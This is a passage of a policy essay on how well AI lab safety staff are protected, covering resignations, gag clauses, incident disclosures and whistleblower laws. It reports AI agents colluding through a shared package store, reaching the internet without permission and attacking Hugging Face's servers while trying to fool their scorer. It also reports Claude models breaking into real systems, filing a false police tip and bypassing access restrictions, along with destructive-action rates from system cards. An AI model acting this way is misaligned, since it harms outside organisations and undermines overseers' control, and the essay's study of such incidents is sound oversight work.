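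Early events gave OpenAI some support. In early August, shortly after dividing up the Preparedness work, the company slowed development of its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold in the company's framework. Someone inside evidently reported the result, and executives acted on it. But the tests may have begun under the old arrangement, and the Hugging Face break-in had just made hacking the danger executives were least able to ignore. A less topical risk, such as a slight increase in a model's knowledge of pathogens, would test the new structure better.

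According to The Next Web, the July change was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a head of research. To show that embedding safety staff in research works, a lab could publish how early those staff get access to a model and how often their objections change a launch date, before and after the move. Without such figures, both sides are reasoning from how organisations usually behave.

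### Resignations and public warnings

Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. By the following week, OpenAI was trying to reassure the public about its commitment to safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

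Leike said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before he left, so fear does not seem to have kept him quiet. The executives had apparently heard his view and decided against it. Whether they failed to act on a warning or just held a different opinion depends on who was right. Tenure protection would have let him stay, but the executives could have kept overruling him.

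Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. According to Fortune (2024), he said OpenAI had placed tighter limits on what he could publish, and that people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from inside the industry. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for human-level AI. There was little sign of a quarrel, and Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had offered to support his work outside the company.

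His complaint about publishing has some corroboration. Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of human-level AI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was suitable to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Two former employees' accounts of the same kind of restriction are better evidence than one, but both describe limits on what the public heard. Staff may have spoken more freely in internal reports, because those reports could not embarrass the company in the press.

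In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so his job was closer to building AI than to overseeing it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, while Anthropic's understood them well but felt locked in a race.

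The reaction inside Anthropic is more informative than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon that staff believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who heads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. Both men spoke under their own names even though they could lose their jobs. Nolan also mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading labs asked for ways to slow down automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatures from OpenAI staff on a petition in the same campaign.

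This is good evidence that at-will removal does not silence safety staff in general, but it is weaker evidence about reports that would delay a launch. Anthropic's leaders have warned about catastrophic risk for years, so an employee who does the same is not contradicting them. Telling an executive that next week's model fails a test is more awkward, even though the claim is far less dramatic. A lab could be very tolerant of general warnings but much less tolerant of bad test results.

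David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years there, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that the problem was the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He wrote that OpenAI relied on releasing products and fixing the problems that emerged, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that those failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

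Robinson wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He thought that new regulations would not be enough. His main complaint was that the rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care. Haste lowers d without changing r, because a hurried overseer can report everything they find and still miss a great deal. For-cause protection would not have given Robinson's team more time to look for problems.

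But culture and job security are more closely linked than his argument may suggest, because employees learn what a company values partly from who leaves and why. Robinson's essay appeared two days after the news of the three dismissals, though Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's article on his resignation reported no connection between the two. The headline phrase, that OpenAI's "culture is broken", also came from someone who had already left (Milmo, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*), and someone who found the culture healthy would have had less reason to quit and no reason to write such an essay.

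### Non-disparagement terms and the Right to Warn letter

Until 2024, OpenAI could put pressure even on former employees. That May, the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

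The overseer's rule in the formal models treats vested shares as safe because dismissal cannot take them away. Under these terms, people could lose those shares for speaking out, even after they had left the company. The terms also affected those who stayed, because an employee who expects to have to choose between criticising the company and keeping a fortune has a reason not to quarrel with it in the first place.

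Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and were signed by senior executives, including Altman. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from them. The company quite possibly never meant to carry out the threat, but it could still silence former employees who believed it. Nobody knows how many kept quiet because of it, though several began to speak more openly after they were released.

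In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, and asked labs to accept four principles:

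- Labs would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk.
- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Labs would support open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets.
- Labs would not retaliate against employees who disclosed confidential information about risks publicly after other channels had failed.

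All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while the one who still worked at Google DeepMind gave his. Their anonymity is a small but unusually direct sign of fear, since the letter contained no secrets and they risked only their employer's displeasure. OpenAI replied that employees could already use an anonymous hotline and that it welcomed rigorous debate.

Platformer fairly observed that the letter accused the company of recklessness without giving many details. The signatories could answer that confidentiality was what they were complaining about, but readers could not tell whether they were withholding evidence of serious danger or had only general worries. When a lab forbids disclosure, it is harder to take its critics seriously or to believe the lab when it says it has nothing to disclose.

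The fourth principle is the most contentious. It would protect an employee who published confidential material because they thought internal channels had failed. A lab would reasonably ask who decides whether those channels have failed. An employee may be mistaken about the danger, or publish details that help an attacker. Reporting to a regulator or another body that can keep secrets avoids much of this difficulty. The dispute over Korbak's and Balesni's contacts suggests that labs and their staff had still not agreed on the limits two years later.

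### Missing comparisons

Like samples of whistleblowers, these cases leave out testers who softened a report and kept their jobs, and testers whose company fixed the problem. Adding more disputed departures would not make the list more representative. OpenAI's prominence may reflect how many reporters cover the company as well as how it treats its staff.

Figures on staff turnover could help, but the best-known one lacks a comparison group. Kokotajlo estimated in 2024 that a group of about 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the safety of human-level AI had shrunk to about 16. If a fifth of comparable researchers elsewhere in the company left over the same period, the same rate would mean six departures from a group of 30, rather than 14. If half of them left, it would mean 15, and turnover among the safety staff would look ordinary. OpenAI was losing many other researchers and executives at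 the time, although it was also hiring quickly, and no public figures compare turnover among safety staff with turnover among similar researchers.

Even an unusually high departure rate would have several explanations. People who joined to work with Sutskever or Leike had a reason to leave when those two did, and Leike soon moved to Anthropic, which was eager to hire his former colleagues. Safety researchers may also resign more readily over principle than people who build products. Kokotajlo, who did not claim to know each person's reasons, suspected that many had left because they thought OpenAI was close to building human-level AI and was not ready to handle the consequences.

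Resignations and dismissals also call for different remedies. Tenure protection could have affected the eight or so dismissals if someone independent had judged the alleged misconduct. It would have done little for Leike, Brundage, Coxon or Robinson, who objected to a lab's priorities, its limits on publishing, its part in a race or its culture. If secure jobs had persuaded them to stay and argue internally, fewer of them might have left and their warnings might have been less public.

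The absence of such departures also doesn't show that a lab's overseers are candid. Nolan points out that Anthropic had largely avoided public criticism from departing staff until Coxon resigned. Its overseers may have felt able to speak, agreed with their managers about most things, or thought that criticism would only help a competitor they trusted less.

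## What labs disclose while their overseers remain removable

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Both labs also let outside evaluators study the records and halted some of their own work. They did this while keeping the power to dismiss most of the people who investigated, so removability doesn't keep all bad news inside a lab. But before the public can read a warning, an overseer has to decide to tell managers, and managers have to decide to publish it. Fear of dismissal mainly affects what overseers tell managers, which outsiders mostly don't see.

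### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task using tools. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact through an internal store of software packages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers. Many had impossible tasks, and they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

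Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data. On July 19 an automated alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company informed Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

This was quick, but OpenAI had little choice. Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so it would probably have identified the source itself. The alert also came from software, so the discovery did not depend on an employee's willingness to speak.

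The first announcement, by OpenAI (2026), described a search for test answers and did not mention the agents' message board or any earlier warning signs. A week later Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the company's brief update with Hugging Face's 23 pages. OpenAI's full report followed on August 26. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it left out the prompt that staff had given the agents. But it included several facts that reflect badly on the company:

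- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in one of the hacking tests. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. They took it offline and fixed some flaws, and the tests resumed on July 7.

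OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not been aware of the message board or its significance in early July. Some of its staff had therefore seen something important that these leaders did not know about, which could have happened because bad news was suppressed or because staff were confused. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents, and it is writing rules on what staff must escalate and who decides. That explanation seems more likely than fear, since nobody had seen agents organise like this before. But it is OpenAI's own, and the report does not describe what the staff who saw the early signs thought or whom they told.

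On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It had never planned to release that model, so the decision put no launch at risk. OpenAI gave up more in response to bad news in August, when it slowed down after its next model reached a critical threshold for hacking.

### What the outside investigators could check

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They used AI agents to help them read roughly 1,300 transcripts, and spoke to nine researchers, whom they described as forthcoming. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they were allowed to say whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions.

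The investigators' work changed the public account. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. The investigators found that the agents were trying more to understand the scorer than to steal answers, which differed from OpenAI's first announcement.

To test whether OpenAI had given them everything, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Few outsiders can check a lab's records for omissions in this way. The investigators' first batch had contained only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After receiving more, they expanded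 and revised their report considerably.

However, the agreement covered seven questions about the agents, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test encouraged the behaviour. It excluded the warning signs in May and the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators could establish what the agents had done, but not why staff had let the tests continue, which would have told them more about candor. OpenAI has since dismissed Korbak, METR's technical contact, so a second investigation could show whether OpenAI's researchers are still as forthcoming.

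### Anthropic's searches

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and announced on July 30 that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cases. In August, staff collecting material for METR came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

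These disclosures are better evidence of candor than OpenAI's, because outsiders do not seem to have known that Claude was responsible for anything. Anthropic also published a result that weakened its best excuse. The company that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation, so Claude might have attacked real systems only by mistake. When Anthropic's researchers edited a transcript to make clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them. Anthropic also paused some training and reassigned some teams until they met security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

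But staff found the January case while preparing records for an outsider who might have found it anyway. As with the repeat measurements in Gujarat, the prospect of a second check may have done more than anyone's job security to get the bad news reported.

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

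The Philadelphia police issued their own statement about one case. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a website about unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to October 7, 81 days after the tip.

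### Late detection and late disclosure

Most of those 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a report that the company discovered it more than two months after July 18. It then took at most 19 days to tell the police. The other incidents have a similar pattern:

| Incident | Time until the lab detected it | Time from detection to publication |
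|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 11–13 | About a week | One day |
| Claude gains access to a real system, January | Six to eight months | Less than six weeks |
| Claude submits a false tip, July 18 | More than two months | Three weeks at most |

In all three cases, detection took longer than disclosure. Late detection suggests a low d in the all-clear formula, which better monitoring would raise but tenure protection might not. Late disclosure would have suggested that somebody was holding the news back.

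The table is less reassuring about individual employees, because the labs date detection from when the company recognised the problem. If a tester had noticed the false tip in August and kept quiet, the case would count as late detection. A lab could look for this by checking whether anyone had opened the relevant transcript earlier, and outside investigators could ask for the same records.

### System cards

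System cards are more useful than incident reports in one respect, because a lab publishes one with every major model, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They also describe problems outsiders might not have found for months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was its first to include a detailed assessment of whether the models might act against their developers' intentions.

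Later cards contain unfavourable figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's rate of destructive actions in one set of coding tests as 18–25%. The evaluators had written the start of the model's output in those tests, which probably made bad behaviour more likely, but a frightened or dishonest team would still have had reasons to omit the figure.

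The same chart shows a rate of 40–48% for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the bad news also showed progress. An overseer risks little by reporting that a new model is half as destructive as the last one. Reporting a result that is worse than the previous model's and close to a threshold that would delay the launch would be a harder test of candor. Someone could check several years of cards to see whether labs report worsening results as prominently as improving ones, and whether they drop tests on which new models do badly.

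Candid system cards do not guarantee action either. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the break-ins partly to motivated reasoning by its models and to their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It noted that its earlier system cards had described both behaviors, so the break-ins happened even after overseers had found the problems.

### Private and public versions of a risk report

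Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the report's own limitations, including the possibility that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the company's admissions, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

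For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

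In this case, Anthropic knew more than it published. But its internal report included those examples, so the report's authors had been candid with their managers about them, and the company withheld them from the public afterwards. It may have had a good reason, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade the monitor. Job protection for the authors would not have changed that decision. The reviewers saw only the internal report, so they could not tell whether its authors had left anything out.

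Anthropic had the right to veto the review and did not use it. For another review two weeks later, METR had much wider access and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One borderline judgement is not evidence of shading, but it would be evidence if a lab's assessments repeatedly landed just below its thresholds, as the Gujarat auditors' readings did.

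### Why disclosure does not settle the matter

Labs can have reasons to publish bad news that are unrelated to how free their overseers feel. Outsiders may already know, as with Hugging Face. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared eleven weeks later, when the incident was already public. The law may also require a report. News that a model is dangerous can also advertise its power. OpenAI's first announcement described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models.

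A lab also chooses what to look for. Anthropic first searched only the hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it missed a case in a test where it wrongly believed Claude could not. Even publishing every result would not reveal a danger that nobody had tested for.

### Comparisons that would be more informative

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since October 2025. Its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviews are hard to compare over time because they cover different subjects, METR's access has changed, and Anthropic has revised some of the thresholds. Anthropic's staff have apparently been removable throughout, so even a clear trend would be weak evidence about the effect of removability.

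A more useful test would compare one lab's reports before and after a change in who can remove their authors. An outside evaluator with access to the test logs could list the serious findings and count how many reached managers and how many reached the public. Suppose the logs contain 20 serious findings, the internal report includes 15, and the system card includes 12. The authors passed on 75% of the findings, and managers published 80% of what they received. If fear had been holding the authors back and the lab then gave them for-cause protection, the share they pass on should rise, though the share managers publish might not change.

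The evaluator would have to count the findings in the logs rather than rely on the lab's verdicts, because the lab can change its thresholds between reports. It would also help to compare the lab with a second one that had not changed its rules. If the authors' share rose by 15 points at the first lab and by 10 at the second, only about 5 points might be due to the new protection. OpenAI's reorganisation in July and its dismissals in October would be hard to use as a test in the other direction, because the Hugging Face break-in changed the company's monitoring and priorities in the same months.

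Labs could start another comparison without changing employment terms. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names its authors and was published with two reviews, one by two Anthropic employees and one by METR. Anthropic can dismiss its own reviewers but not METR's. If labs published many such pairs, readers could see whether employees consistently criticized the same reports more mildly than outsiders did. Employees might also be milder because they know about safeguards that outsiders have not seen, so both groups would need the same documents.

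## What protects lab overseers today

A rule can protect an overseer by preventing removal or by making the employer pay compensation afterwards. A court order kept Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve during her lawsuit, while the inspectors general whom Trump fired in 2025 could at best hope for back pay. The prospect of compensation can encourage candor because it leaves an overseer with less to lose. But if a lab fires a tester a week before a launch and a court awards damages two years later, somebody else will have finished the tests and the public will already have been using the model.

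The laws that apply to lab employees mostly compensate them after a dismissal, although California's includes a provision that could stop one. None requires a lab to justify dismissing an overseer who has not made a legally protected report.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who measures a model's hacking ability almost certainly qualifies, but an engineer who notices a danger by chance probably does not, and neither does a contractor.

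Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The narrow definition of who is eligible does little harm to overseers because it covers them. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of broken laws rather than of dangers.

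A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, the risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Many real concerns don't qualify. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the OpenAI executive who opposed the company's plan for erotica had raised concerns about child safety. Those concerns would be hard to fit into the definition.

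An employee may also report a breach of the act's transparency rules, and this option may be more useful in practice. A lab may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and one with annual revenue above $500 million must follow its own published framework. If a manager rewrites a system card until it misleads readers about such a risk, the overseer who drafted it can report the change without proving that the model is dangerous. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so replacing one adjective with a milder one would probably not be a breach.

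The act protects reports to four kinds of recipient:

- California's attorney general
- A federal authority
- A person with authority over the employee
- Another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. A lab that cited misconduct would therefore have to produce evidence of it. A successful employee can also recover legal fees.

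A temporary court order could stop a dismissal. A judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke the rules, and must consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees. This gives a Californian judge an explicit reason, which Judge Reyes lacked in the inspectors general's case, to consider the colleagues who stay behind. Their silence may matter more to the public than one person's lost salary. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it cannot stop the lab from dismissing the employee for something unrelated to the claim.

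Large labs must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the reports quarterly with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) counted the protection of internal reporting among the act's strengths. This reporting channel allows a tester's warning to reach directors even if the tester's manager objects. But if only three people ran the test, an anonymous tester may be easy to identify.

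There are no official figures yet on how often employees have used these rules. The attorney general's first annual summary of their reports is due in 2027.

### Telling a private evaluator

Suppose a lab employee who tests for catastrophic risks tells METR, a private nonprofit, that the lab left bad results out of the material it gave METR. The act covers the employee because of that work. The subject of the disclosure probably qualifies too if the omission hides a catastrophic danger or violates the lab's published framework.

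METR does not appear to qualify as a recipient, because it is not the attorney general or a federal authority and has no authority over the employee. A lawyer might argue that METR's staff fit the fourth category, because they assess these risks, the California Legislature did not specify whose employee a "covered employee" must be, and the act requires courts to interpret it liberally. But the wording closely follows California's older whistleblower law, where the similar phrase refers to a colleague, and the rest of the section concerns a developer's own staff. An employee would be unwise to rely on this argument.

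SB 53 therefore encourages labs to use outside evaluators, by requiring large labs to describe how they do so, but it does not protect employees who speak frankly to those evaluators. Korbak said OpenAI gave his contacts with METR as the reason for dismissing him. Those contacts would probably have fallen outside the act whatever they contained. An employee in this position would be safer taking the same information to the attorney general or to the federal government's own AI testers. But those officials might not be able to correct the evaluator's report before a launch.

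This gap will soon affect more people. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. SB 53 would protect an employee who reported a qualifying danger to one of those evaluators, but not one who reported it to a private auditor.

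OpenAI's published protocols for its embedded evaluators include a section on discussions with employees. Clear permission from the company would help an employee later accused of leaking. But the company can withdraw that permission, and if the company breached it, a court would not necessarily treat the breach as retaliation.

### New York and the duty to report incidents

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The original bill protected employees who reported risks, but legislators removed that protection from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lab employees in New York therefore have to rely on the state's general labour law, which covers current and former employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a breach of law or a substantial and specific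 danger to public health or safety. Courts can order reinstatement and back pay. The labour law covers more people than SB 53 and doesn't have SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties.

The RAISE Act puts its duties on companies. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that developers must report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and share enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Employees cannot sue under the act because it gives private citizens no right of action, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance.

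A legal duty to report can help a removable overseer present a warning as compliance instead of personal judgement, but only if the event meets the legal definition. In California, an incident generally has to cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or involve a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and deception in a test designed to produce it does not count. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so whether the company had to report the attack probably depended on how a regulator would classify the agents' behaviour. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

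Earlier warning signs are even less likely to qualify. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this.

### European whistleblower rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers, so it can cover the staff of an evaluator hired by a lab. Any of these people may report to the company or to a public authority, including the European Commission's AI Office, which has an anonymous channel. They need reasonable grounds to believe the information was true.

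The directive also protects people who go public, usually after an authority has failed to act within three months, or immediately if the public is in imminent danger. This resembles the most contentious demand in the Right to Warn letter, but the directive sets a deadline after which the other channels count as having failed.

An employer that punishes someone who has made a protected report must prove that it had another reason. Member states must offer compensation, as well as temporary relief during a case, so European courts can also keep the person in their job.

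Most overseers at American labs, however, work in the United States and would probably struggle to challenge a dismissal there in a European court. SB 53 does not protect their reports to the AI Office, because the office is neither a federal authority nor California's attorney general. A tester in San Francisco could send the AI Office good evidence that a lab had broken European law and still have no clear protection in Europe or the United States.

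### The federal bill

In May 2025, U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report AI-related breaches of federal law, or failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public health, safety or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress.

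The bill's supporters worry about its reference to an appropriate response. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A company could defend itself by showing that it had responded, however superficially. Gitau and colleagues work with organisations that campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, but their reading of the text is plausible. They know of no other federal whistleblower law with this wording. They also note that the bill would not protect someone who reported a breach of state law such as SB 53, or an evaluator's employees who report on a lab that does not employ them.

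The bill's remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages. Contracts could not waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration. The burden of proof is similar to California's, but the bill has no equivalent of California's temporary orders, so it would mainly compensate people after they won.

Double back pay may be worth less than it sounds to someone paid largely in shares. In the earlier example of the overseer's rule, the safety lead stood to lose $300,000 in salary and $1.2 million in unvested shares. Speaking up raised the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, and the lead would do so only if the expected cost was below $100,000. Double back pay would bring in $600,000. Ignoring legal costs and the chance of getting the job back, the lead would have to be at least 83% sure of winning. If the court also replaced the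 shares, a 28% chance would be enough. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention shares because courts have not settled how to treat unvested ones.

The bill is not law. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, showed it still in a Senate committee in July 2026, with no recorded activity. Unless it passes first, it will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A June 2026 discussion draft from Representative Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also contains a section against retaliation, so the idea may survive in a larger bill.

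### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's strongest internal overseer, its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, gets its power from an agreement with Delaware and California. The two states' attorneys general attached conditions to the company's October 2025 restructuring, under which the nonprofit controls a for-profit corporation. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). When directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

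The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) protects the committee's powers more than it protects the committee's members. OpenAI must give notice before any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement does not mention notice before a member is replaced, list permitted reasons for removal or require anyone's consent. It names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as chair only at the time of the restructuring. Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include a new chair.

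The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, so the board presumably chooses and replaces its members. Sam Altman has a seat on that board but cannot remove a committee member on his own. Kolter cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. In September 2026 every other nonprofit director also sat on the corporation's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who served only the nonprofit. The two directors who joined in July each ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer. Those ties could make them reluctant to stop a launch, much as a large shareholding might make an audit committee member less willing to protect an auditor.

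In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays to models, had caused others by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. This is some evidence that the committee has real influence over the business, although Kolter was describing his own committee and nobody has published which models it delayed or why.

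It is less clear what the committee knows. Its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company, and could not establish whether anyone had told them about the problems that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Under the California agreement, the corporation must provide the people and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. The committee could therefore probably get its own testers if the board insisted, but the agreement gives it no right to publish its findings.

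OpenAI's internal advisory group, which the chief executive or a designee appoints, has much weaker protection. Not For Private Gain points out that the group's responsibilities appear in the company's *Preparedness Framework* but not in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53. California can fine a large lab up to $1 million for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, so the state may be unable to enforce OpenAI's promises about the group.

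SB 53 could give overseers modest protection against reorganisation. Large labs must describe their internal governance in the safety frameworks the law requires, and must publish and justify any material change to them within 30 days. A lab that named its catastrophic-risk team in its framework might therefore have to explain publicly why it had dissolved the team, though it would not need permission to dissolve it.

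### Anthropic's trust and its safety officer

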